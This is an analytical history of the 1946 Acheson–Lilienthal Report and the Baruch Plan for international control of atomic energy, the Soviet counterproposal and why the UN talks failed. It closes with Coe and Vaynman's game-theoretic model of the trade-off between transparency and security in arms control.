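The board started with the obvious scheme, a treaty in which states would promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check, but gave it up.

The first difficulty with inspection was technical, because a state needs much the same mines, enrichment plants and reactors for nuclear power as for bombs. An inspector at a lawful reactor would therefore have to establish what the owner meant to do with the plutonium. Experts from the Manhattan Project told the board that every stage from the mine to the weapon needed some control, and that checks at any one stage would not be reliable enough on their own. By one estimate, a single plant that enriched uranium by pumping it through membranes would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, including any recent discoveries those people wanted to hide,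 because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

The board gave even more weight to human problems. It doubted that first-rate scientists would take a job auditing and looking for signs of bad faith, and it feared attracting the sort of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. The inspectors would be foreigners with special privileges who questioned people of every rank, kept track of where scientists worked and saw industrial secrets. The board thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone.

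National rivalry lay behind all this. If every state may own plants that can be converted to make bombs, each will fear that another is about to convert its plants, and that fear gives it a reason to cheat first. Barnard and colleagues concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" in a ban that relied on inspection and similar policing. They still considered inspection vital and looked for a way to give inspectors less to do.

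### Dangerous and safe activities

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed making it illegal for states to do the dangerous work at all. If only an international authority may mine uranium, an inspector who finds anyone else's mine does not have to establish what the uranium is for, because the mine itself is a violation. The report compared the opening of such a mine to a "red light". The same rule would apply to a reactor that made plutonium. Other countries would get a warning when a state began the work, perhaps years before it had a bomb.

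This depended on uranium, because the board was confident that no other natural material could sustain a chain reaction. Reactors could turn thorium, another heavy metal, into fissile material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. Controlling all uranium would therefore have been enough in principle, but the board added thorium in case some uranium escaped control.

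The board wanted the authority to own only the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, because a total monopoly would disrupt industry, be hard to live under, and bring back some of the irritation and deceit that the board expected from inspection. It called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, or turning that material into a weapon. A plant also counted as dangerous if small alterations would let it solve one of these problems.

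Some of the activities the report classed as safe depended on "denaturing", or mixing fissile material with another form of the same element to spoil it for bombs while leaving it usable as reactor fuel.

| Activity | Class | The board's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Every route to a bomb begins here. |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | It yields material for bombs. |
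| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | Dangerous | It yields material for bombs. |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | It turns the material into a weapon. |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | They contribute nothing to a bomb. |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe under licence | They contain and produce too little fissile material. |
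| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe under licence, with more supervision | A state would need two or three years to turn the fuel of one reactor into a few bombs. |

The board called the case in the last row "more marginal". The safe reactors also depended on the dangerous ones, because only the authority's plants could make their fuel. According to the chapter on safe and dangerous activities in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the authority would produce roughly half of the world's nuclear power. The board expected new discoveries to move the boundary between safe and dangerous work, and it asked the authority to review that boundary continually.

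### The Atomic Development Authority

The board called the proposed owner the Atomic Development Authority. It would be a United Nations agency with its own charter and an international staff.

The authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and keep the stockpiles. It would also survey the world for new deposits, so its geologists would need access to every country. The board hoped the surveys would rule out more and more territory, but it insisted that the authority have the right to return to any region when new knowledge made that necessary.

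The authority would also take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford and build others. Its laboratories would work on power reactors and atomic explosives. Although the authority was meant to prevent nuclear war, the board thought it should study explosives because ignorance of what such weapons could do was dangerous, and rival states should not be the ones to find out. An authority that only policed others would soon fail to recognise new ways to make a bomb.

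States and firms could do the rest. A university that wanted a research reactor would work through its government to submit a design, get a licence and lease denatured fuel, which the authority would still own. The authority's engineers would visit to give technical help and would see what was being done there. The board expected these visits to reveal more than formal inspections and to cause less offence. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the government concerned to let the authority's staff in.

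The board planned no systematic or large-scale inspection beyond raw materials. It admitted that a state could camouflage a single illegal plant, but believed nobody could hide the whole effort needed to go from mine to bomb on a threatening scale. That was reasonable for an effort the size of the Manhattan Project. The board also assumed that the authority would have accounted for nearly all the uranium, including what states had mined before the authority existed.

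### Spreading the plants among nations

In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, and other countries could rely only on American good intentions. The board proposed to write a "strategic balance" into the authority's charter. The authority would spread its mines, plants and stockpiles so that no country would be far ahead if the authority or the United Nations collapsed. It would choose the host countries for the large plants on security grounds. Each host could then pick a site that suited its economy and use the electricity the plant generated as a by-product.

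Suppose the plan is in full operation and a government sends troops to seize the authority's plutonium reactor on its soil. The board did not expect to stop them, since a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". The government now has a working reactor, perhaps a plant for extracting plutonium, and whatever fissile material is on the site. The authority would have kept that material to a minimum and, where possible, denatured it. The government has no bombs, because the plan does not allow any state to own them.

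In the chapter on organisation in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board estimates that the government would need "a year or more" after the seizure to make enough bombs to have an important influence on the outcome of a war. Other countries would know about the seizure at once, and could take over the authority's plants on their own territory and begin making bombs at about the same time. They could also use the year to threaten or attack the offender with ordinary weapons, although the board wrote only of countermeasures that nations might take "alone or in concert".

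The board promised protection against a surprise attack. After a seizure, the major powers might still race to build bombs, but they would have warning and start roughly level. Countries without a plant would have to depend on those with one. The estimate was also of the time needed to build a militarily important number of bombs. A country might build its first bomb sooner, and Japan had surrendered after two.

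The plan gave the United States a further advantage while the authority was being built. The existing plants would remain on American soil until there were others elsewhere, so the board told American readers that they would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. This met one of the board's own tests, that a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the scheme failed. For the same reason, a Soviet reader could conclude that the early years would be the most dangerous for Moscow.

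### The plan for staged disclosure

The United States could not hand its plants to an authority that did not know how they worked, so the plan required it to give up its secrets eventually. Acheson's committee wanted this to happen gradually. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US House of Representatives, credits the committee with insisting on a step-by-step approach. In its covering letter the committee set out at least four points at which information would have to be released:

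1. For talks to begin, the United States would release what people needed to judge whether the plan could work. The information would go to the delegates at the United Nations and to the national legislatures that had to approve the result. It would be theoretical and descriptive, mostly about peaceful uses, and would include almost no know-how.
2. Once governments had set up the authority, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge. It would not yet receive know-how or anything about building a bomb.
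3. By the time the authority was ready to run industrial plants, it would receive the know-how for them.
4. When the authority was ready to take over research on explosives, it would receive the design and construction of the bomb.

In the board's slightly different version of the rule, whenever the authority began work in a field, it had to have all the practical and theoretical information on that field early enough to plan. Since raw materials came first, it would need practical knowledge about uranium ore early. All member states would have the same duty to share what they knew.

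To find out how much information the United States would have to disclose for the talks, the board used a secret study from December 1945. Seven scientists had sorted the Manhattan Project's unpublished information into three classes. They wanted to release the first promptly and the second eventually, because lasting secrecy would hold back American science, and to keep the last secret unless there was effective international control. The board found that the talks needed nothing from the last class and only about a third of the items in the second. The United States would therefore mostly be disclosing earlier what its own scientists already recommended releasing.

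The committee estimated that this first release might save as much as a year for a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb within five years, but would make no appreciable difference to a country that needed considerably longer. Leaving aside Britain and Canada, the committee seriously doubted that any country could build a bomb in five years. It underestimated the Soviet Union, but the first release would probably have saved the Soviets little time, because their spies had already delivered much more information.

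The authority would take control of physical things in a similar order, first raw materials, then production plants and finally explosives. The board thought the system could work only if raw materials came first, and it left most of the remaining timetable to negotiation. The committee stressed that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the authority opened. It would have to stop at some later stage.

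The United States could keep its plants until it was satisfied with what other countries had done. As it released its secrets, its security would therefore depend increasingly on the physical assets it still held. The board also warned that releasing information too cautiously could prevent the authority from ever being established.

Under the plan, other countries would have taken a considerable risk early on. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium while the United States was still free to make bombs. In return it would have received scientific information and a promise about later stages. The board left the dates open, so a negotiator could have offered an early end to American bomb production, but the plan did not require this.

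### Denaturing

The board wrote that denaturing would make fissile material unusable in a bomb "by any methods we now know" unless someone removed the added substance. It acknowledged that this removal was possible and that future methods might change its conclusion. Newspaper readers could easily miss these qualifications, and Groves called together scientists from the project to clarify the matter. On 9 April, twelve days after the report came out, they issued a statement whose twelve signers included Oppenheimer and Thomas. Atomic Archive reprints the statement with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Department of State, 1946).

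They wrote that denatured material could in some cases still make a bomb, though a much less effective one. They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a plant to remove the added substance and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had such a plant. They advised against counting on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed.

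Denaturing works best with uranium. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 cannot explode, and a state must enrich it again before using it in a weapon. The physicist DeVolpi describes a later programme that diluted 500 tonnes of Soviet weapon-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations.

The board's plan would have made enrichment easier to obtain. The authority would have needed enrichment plants and would have placed them in several countries to keep a strategic balance. A government that seized one of these plants along with the fuel from its licensed reactors might have needed only months to make a weapon from it, while the board had estimated two or three years for a government that seized the fuel alone. A reactor fueled with uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238 would also have turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, although the board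 claimed that its safe power reactors would produce no new fissile material unless someone added uranium or thorium.

The idea fails altogether for plutonium. The added substance would be plutonium-240 or plutonium-242, which form naturally when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. Both spontaneously release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion, and both give off heat. Nuclear Policy 101's online course *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* explains that weapon designers had thought of ways around the problem before the first test in 1945 and proved them in tests later in the decade. A statement collected in CCNR's *Findings on Plutonium* says that even simple bombs made with reactor plutonium would have a yield "reliably in the kiloton range", equal to at least a thousand tons of TNT.

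A state with a licensed reactor running on denatured plutonium could therefore have removed the fuel, separated the plutonium chemically and used it in a bomb. The board's estimate of two or three years partly relied on the state having to separate the plutonium from the denaturant, a step it could have skipped. The authority could have responded by leasing only uranium fuel and taking it back after use, since it would still own the fuel. Otherwise it would have had to run the power reactors itself, which would have brought it close to the total monopoly that the board wanted to avoid. The case for international ownership of mines and enrichment plants did not depend on denaturing, and the twelve scientists made a similar point when they said the plan did not rely on denaturing alone.

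### What would happen to a violator

The board described in detail how countries would learn of a violation, but said almost nothing about what they should do next. It wanted the warning to come early enough for "appropriate action", but did not say what that action would be or who would decide on it. Although it suggested that the Security Council oversee the authority, it did not say whether a permanent member could use its veto to protect itself. The report also did not say what should happen if a government refused the International Court's request to open a suspected site.

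The omission was partly deliberate. The board said it had not tried to settle the questions that would arise in negotiations with other countries. It had also designed the strategic balance so that states could respond to a seizure by taking over the plants on their own territory, without waiting for a vote. That would have worked best against the most blatant violation. If a government instead kept geologists out of one province for six months and blamed a local emergency, other governments would have had to decide whether to end the whole system over it, and the board gave them no milder response. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the American plan, considered the gap serious and added punishments that no veto could block.

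### Whether international managers could replace rivalry

The board's largest assumption was that international ownership would remove national rivalry from the dangerous work, when it might only have moved that rivalry inside the authority. Governments would have competed over which countries got the plants, which mines stayed open, what compensation the mines' owners received and who held the senior posts. The board raised several of these questions itself and answered most of them by saying they were manageable. Such confidence came naturally to men who ran large organisations, but none of them had run one jointly owned by the United States and the Soviet Union.

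Later critics make related objections. Wu faults American policy for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Summerscales describes the scheme as "trust-based" and thinks it depended on Soviet cooperation. Nuclear Policy 101 finds the controls too demanding for Moscow and traces them to an exaggerated fear. The board assumed that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons, so only very strict controls would be enough. The course replies that a country can protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back, which may deter an attack. This fairly describes what happened later, but no country had such forces in 1946, and deterrence has kept the risk of nuclear war in place.

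Oppenheimer defended international management in 1948, in a passage that Wu quotes. He thought control had only ever looked possible if people of many nationalities worked closely together. He also thought atomic energy was an unusually good place to begin, because physics was international by tradition and had no established pattern of national control. The first argument is stronger, because staff who designed and ran reactors would have known more about cheating than outside auditors. But the United States Army had controlled American atomic work since 1942, and by 1948 both the American and the Soviet governments had large national programmes to protect.

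The description "trust-based" is also only partly accurate. The board required good faith for the plan to start, but it planned for a member that joined intending to cheat, and it made the forbidden acts easy to recognise. A defender can also ask, as the board did when it had doubts, what the alternatives were. The board found none that it could tolerate. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, later provided an alternative. It mainly inspects plants that states own, which is close to the arrangement the board had thought hopeless as the main safeguard. Summerscales considers this more limited role more realistic, partly because prospectors had found by the 1950s that uranium was more plentiful than people had believed.

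The board wrote that uranium and thorium were fairly abundant and that prospectors would find many new sources, but it expected rich deposits to occur only in special geological conditions. More deposits would have given the proposed international authority more territory to survey and more mines to own, but it would still have been illegal for anyone else to own a mine.

In 1950 Acheson, by then Secretary of State, asked the US Atomic Energy Commission whether the technical basis for international control still held. Its acting chairman replied in *The Acting Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Pike)* that nobody had found a way to release atomic energy on a large scale without uranium or thorium. Even the hydrogen bomb, which the Americans were then developing, would need a fission explosion to set it off. The board had been right about this, but three changes had "profoundly"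 altered the plan's assumptions. The Soviet Union had made atomic weapons, nuclear power was developing more slowly than the planners had hoped, and the United States had accumulated large stocks of uranium-235 and plutonium. An authority set up in 1946 could have followed nearly all the material from the mines onward, but one set up in 1950 would also have had to find out how much each side had already made.

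## The Baruch Plan, the Soviet answer and why the talks failed

In March 1946, the month the Acheson–Lilienthal Report came out, Truman chose Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch was a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, and Truman gave him the power to make policy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and wanted a plan of his own. He chose as advisers friends and associates who knew little about atomic matters, and Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch.

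The UN General Assembly had asked the twelve-member Commission to propose ways to exchange basic science, limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and protect countries that followed the rules against those that broke them. The Assembly wanted the work done in stages but did not set their order. The United States and the Soviet Union spent the rest of 1946 arguing over what should come first.

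### What Baruch changed

At the Commission's opening session on 14 June, Baruch told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". In the speech, which Atomic Archive reprints, he kept the Atomic Development Authority as owner or manager of all dangerous activity. His main addition was punishment, which the Acheson–Lilienthal board had hardly discussed.

Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance for five offences: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating material for one, seizing the authority's property, obstructing its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. He suggested the United Nations could also hold individuals responsible, on the principles the Allies were applying at Nuremberg. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such penalties, but Baruch said there must be "no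 veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

This clause drew the most attention, though several critics thought it pointless. Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse and nobody would care about the veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, added that the other countries would then be free to act as they saw fit, even to go to war.

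Their argument is strongest for a flagrant violation. If a permanent member only kept the authority's geologists out of one province, other countries would hardly go to war over it, but they might vote for economic penalties, which the offender could veto. Baruch had identified a real problem, but Moscow was especially unlikely to accept his solution, because Soviet leaders already thought the Americans had an unfair advantage in the Security Council, as a Los Alamos historian tells Summerscales. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch also made it very hard for himself to compromise on the veto by stressing it so much to the American public.

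Baruch also called for the authority, as one of its first tasks, to gather complete information on the world's uranium and thorium supplies and bring them under its "dominion". His wording covered every country, and the Acheson–Lilienthal board had also put raw materials first, so this was less of a change than Zaidi and Dafoe suggest when they describe it as a survey of Soviet resources. But the Soviet Union would have given up the most in such a survey, because it had kept its deposits secret.

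The third change favoured private industry. The board had wanted the authority to own or lease every useful mine. Baruch said that control should vary with the type of deposit, and that once controls were in place the authority should interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as handing mining and refining to private companies, which the authority would only inspect or license. The speech was vaguer than that, but it left room for private mines. Inspectors at a lawful private mine would have had to find out where the ore went, a problem the board had tried to avoid.

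Baruch was more definite than the board about when the United States would disarm. Once the control system was working and the punishments were in place, the country would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its know-how. Until then, it would release only the information that the talks and each later stage required. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans would give up little in the early stages and could withdraw after learning what those stages revealed.

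### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his own plan on 19 June. The text, which the UN library catalogues as the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), was three pages long. It reversed Baruch's order by banning the bomb first and leaving most of the control system for later.

| | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
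|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Countries set up the authority and its controls in stages, and the ban on bombs takes full effect once the system works. | Countries ban the bomb at once, and UN committees then work on control and the exchange of information. |
| Who disarms, and when | The United States disposes of its bombs after the controls and punishments are in operation. | Every country with bombs, which then meant only the United States, destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect. |
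| Inspection | The authority's staff have access to every country, survey its uranium and run the dangerous plants. | A committee under the Security Council sees that countries keep the agreement. |
| Veto | No country can veto the punishment of a violator. | The veto applies to all atomic matters. |
| Penalties | The treaty fixes them in advance, and they follow quickly and automatically. | Each country punishes violations under its own laws. |

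Critics took the last row to mean that a government would be left to punish itself for breaking the treaty. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a closed committee meeting at the end of July that this was a misinterpretation and that the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself. Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. After more than three years of debate, a speaker in the UN General Assembly still objected that the Soviet plan banned atomic weapons without an effective way to enforce the ban.

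The Soviet draft still had one advantage over Baruch's plan, since it committed the United States to a date for disarming. The Americans had promised to disarm when the control system was fully effective, but they would have a large say in deciding when that was.

### From the speeches to the vote

According to Atomic Archive's history of the Manhattan Project, the UN talks were a debate in name only, and neither side "budged an inch" for six months. Soviet records show a little movement, at least in public positions. David Holloway discusses these records in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), an introduction to cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.

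On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Lavrentii Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and the next day Molotov addressed the General Assembly. His earlier remarks in New York had led American officials to expect a mild speech, but he called Baruch's plan a way to keep the American monopoly and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

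Molotov also called for a ban on atomic weapons as the most important part of general disarmament. Baruch had originally wanted to include general disarmament in his plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that leaving it out gave the Soviets an opening. The Americans replied that Molotov had said nothing about international control. On 7 November, Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent control with special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that the permanent inspection of atomic energy be separate from the temporary inspection of other arms reductions.

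This was a real change from Gromyko's dismissal of inspection in July, but it committed the Soviet Union to little, because the new bodies would work within a system where it had a veto, and Molotov did not say what inspectors could visit. Holloway thinks that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and so needed an alternative that sounded reasonable.

Baruch submitted his proposals for the Commission's report on 5 December, and the Commission approved the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That morning Gromyko had again demanded an early treaty banning atomic weapons. The report instead made the ban one part of a treaty covering the whole control system, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

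Holloway places this vote in the Commission, and UN Security Council records support him, although Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Council. The Council's agenda lists the report as one that the Commission's chairman sent to the Council on 31 December. No country had a veto in the Commission, so the Soviet abstention could not block the report there. In the Council, however, the Soviet Union could use its existing veto to block the plan, which would have limited that veto.

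On 10 March 1947 the Security Council passed a resolution that treated any agreement on separate parts of the Commission's report as preliminary and asked for a second one. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, says the Baruch Plan was a dead letter by then. The Commission finished its second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted that the talks had reached a stalemate. The Council took up the third report on 22 June (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting*, 1948).

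In November 1948 the General Assembly expressed deep concern at the impasse and pressed for more talks. By then the two sides had discussed production quotas for atomic materials, but a draft directive to the Soviet delegation that month called quotas useless unless the weapons were banned. Wu dates the final suspension of the talks to November 1949, two months after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test.

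### Wallace's two cards

Wallace had supported Stimson's proposal to approach Moscow in 1945. In September 1946 he publicly attacked the American plan, mainly because of the order of its steps. He compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its progress in atomic research and of its uranium and thorium supplies. The much stronger American cards were a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet the Americans wanted the Soviets to show both their cards first, and would then decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

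The objection was strong because information cannot be taken back. If the United States had withdrawn after the survey, it would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet Union got its uranium. The Soviet Union would have received some scientific information, much of which its spies had already supplied.

American officials thought the Soviet order of steps was reckless. Baruch had said in June that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon. The United States had rapidly demobilised its army after the war, and according to OSTI its leaders saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. They also feared that the Soviet Union would keep building a bomb in secret after the Americans had destroyed theirs. The fear was well founded, since Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945.

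But disarming first would have been easier to reverse than the survey. The United States had only about seven bombs in January 1946, and if the Americans had destroyed them, they would still have known how to make more. The danger was that they might not have learned in time that they needed to, because Gromyko's draft gave them no dependable way to detect a Soviet programme.

Both sides could have moved at the same time. When the survey began, the United States could have started a freeze like the one Vannevar Bush and General Groves had suggested in 1945, with new fissile material stored as metal bars. Baruch's speech offered nothing similar, so nobody learned whether Moscow would have accepted such an offer.

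### Sincerity, terms and Stalin

Some historians doubt that the Americans wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". They conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, the history on which they rely most, takes its title from Washington's belief that the atomic monopoly let the United States coerce other countries. Many officials also expected to stay ahead in any arms race for a decade or more, so they had little reason to make large concessions to prevent one.

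Baruch shared this confidence. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) quotes him as saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". This suggests that he expected the Soviets to give in, not that he wanted the talks to fail. Other Americans clearly wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historians Herken and Barton Bernstein, find every indication that the board which wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report believed its plan could work.

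There is evidence that Baruch's terms made agreement harder. Robert Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He thought the Americans should have dealt directly with the top Soviet leaders instead of relying on the United Nations. Summerscales writes that Moscow was cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but rejected Baruch's version immediately.

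Bernstein attributes the lack of scrutiny of the American plans to scientists' priorities in 1946. They put far more energy into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home, the fight that led to the McMahon Act, than into analysing their government's proposals for international control. Otherwise, they might have pressed harder on weaknesses such as the order of steps. But going back to the original report would have removed only some of Moscow's objections, because that report put the steps in much the same order.

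Several historians consider Stalin the largest obstacle. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko find in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* that he was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. He did not seem to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up with the Americans or make up the difference with larger conventional forces. Craig and Radchenko also think he took "scientific exchange" to mean getting secrets out of the United States. If they are right, Stalin lacked the fear that Niels Bohr and the Acheson–Lilienthal board had counted on to make governments cooperate.

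Holloway reaches a similar conclusion. He points out that Stalin and Molotov could follow the negotiations closely without thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. He also quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko's testimony is important because he took part in the talks, but it came late, and it leaves open whether Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did or because he was sure they would keep theirs.

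Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. One was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans might have been too dangerous for the Soviet Union to allow. That problem would have remained even with a sincere American negotiator, better terms and a more willing Soviet leader.

### The transparency–security trade-off

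In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman build a general model of this problem. Arms are expensive, so two rivals would both be better off if they skipped the arms race and agreed to the settlement it would eventually produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove this fear by letting inspectors in, so they ask why it refuses.

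They answer that inspectors see more than they came to check. Inspectors who confirm that a military base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Transparency therefore reduces the danger of cheating but makes the inspected state less secure.

In the model, one state might arm and the other watches it. Each round goes as follows:

1. The watching state offers a settlement of their disputes, or takes costly action such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
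2. The other state chooses whether to admit monitors, and then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. The investment costs something and may or may not succeed in that round. If it succeeds, the state can demand a better settlement from then on.
4. The watching state may or may not detect the investment. Monitors make detection more likely, but they may also improve its prospects in a conflict.

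Without an agreement, the second state stays closed and arms. An agreement can hold only if cheating does not pay, which Coe and Vaynman write as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret investment succeeds, τ is the chance of detecting it if it has not yet succeeded, and k is its cost. W is what the state can expect once it has armed, and V is what it can expect after being punished. S is the total value that the agreement saves, and δ discounts the future. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose, because its rival will end the agreement if it detects the investment or if the investment succeeds and becomes known.

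The transparency requirement is the lowest value of τ that satisfies this condition. The security requirement sets a maximum, above which the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping any agreement the other side would accept. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement can work.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. It reduces the model's repeated rounds to a single decision. Two states have 100 points to divide. Under an agreement, the inspecting state gets 60 and the inspected state gets 40. An arms race wastes 20 points and leaves them with 50 and 30. If the inspected state cheats, it gets 70 undetected and 30 if inspectors catch it.

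The inspecting state can also break the agreement and use what its inspectors have learned to compete in an arms race. It then gets 50 points plus a bonus that grows with the chance of detection. When detection is certain, the bonus is 10 points if inspectors see little besides the forbidden activity, but 30 if they also see military secrets.

| Chance of detecting cheating | Inspected state's average return from cheating (40 if it complies) | Inspecting state's return from breaking the agreement if inspectors see little else (60 if it complies) | The same return if inspectors also see military secrets |
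|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62 | 52 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 65 |
| 80% | 38 | 58 | 74 |

If inspectors see little besides violations, an 80% chance of detection is enough, because each state does slightly better by complying. If they also see military secrets, none of the detection rates in the table works. At 20%, the inspected state is safe but would cheat. At 80%, it would not cheat, but its rival would exploit the inspections. Dividing the points differently doesn't help, because even with certain detection the inspected state would need at least 30 points and the inspecting state at least 80, and they have only 100 to share.

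Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspection reveals nothing else of military value, an agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however much the two states distrust each other. The states can increase monitoring until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

### What the model explains about 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe apply Coe and Vaynman's argument to the Baruch Plan, which Coe and Vaynman do not discuss themselves. Gromyko's original draft resembles a "closed deal" in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which each side relies mainly on its own intelligence to catch cheating. The Americans could not rely on theirs. They had no satellites, and the Soviet test of 1949 took most of their intelligence officials by surprise.

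The Baruch Plan resembles an open deal, in which the inspected state helps with the monitoring. It would have sent foreign surveyors across the Soviet Union, a closed country, while the United States had atomic bombs and long-range bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

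The direct evidence that officials reasoned this way comes from later. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. A 1963 American government paper said the Soviets mainly worried that inspectors would find targets for an attack. In the 1946 cables, as Holloway describes them, Stalin and Molotov discussed how to answer American criticism but did not explain what they feared from inspectors.

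Coe and Vaynman also think a ban on producing fissile material is easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production plants are few, large and slow, while weapons work can be hidden on many military bases. The Acheson–Lilienthal board was therefore sensible to focus on controlling production, but the survey of raw materials in its plan was more dangerous for Moscow.

Better drafting can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused, and the Americans later realised that they could not accept such inspections in their own factories either. Negotiators then limited the most intrusive inspections to one production site and devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of others. The two countries signed the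 treaty in 1987. Baruch and Gromyko could not have used this solution because nobody had comparable equipment in 1946.

### What the model leaves out

The main dispute in 1946 was over who should move first, which Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover. They ask whether a state will refrain from acquiring new arms. In their online appendix, both states can arm, but neither has to give up weapons it already owns while the other opens its territory. Wallace's objection was about that transition. An agreement that would be stable once in force is of little use if neither side can safely take the first step.

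The model also assumes that both states know the costs, the chances of success and what each would gain from a conflict. In 1946 the Americans thought the Soviet Union lacked both the uranium and the industrial skill to build a bomb soon. If they had expected one in 1949, they might have offered more. And the model treats arms as a way to get a better settlement, so a generous enough offer can replace them. If Stalin wanted a bomb for its own sake, no American concession would have been enough.

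A ban on all reactors and uranium mines would have been much easier to check, but governments hoped for cheap electricity from nuclear power. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model does not cover costly limits on civilian activity. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine this dilemma for technologies with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception*. Vaynman's later book gives more attention to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), it argues that uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

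An international monitor such as the Atomic Development Authority could have eased the problem by reporting whether a country was complying and keeping everything else confidential. Coe and Vaynman point out that this requires both sides to trust the monitor to report cheating and to keep out spies. In the 1990s the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Stalin, whose own agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project, would have had good reason to expect American spies in an authority with American staff.

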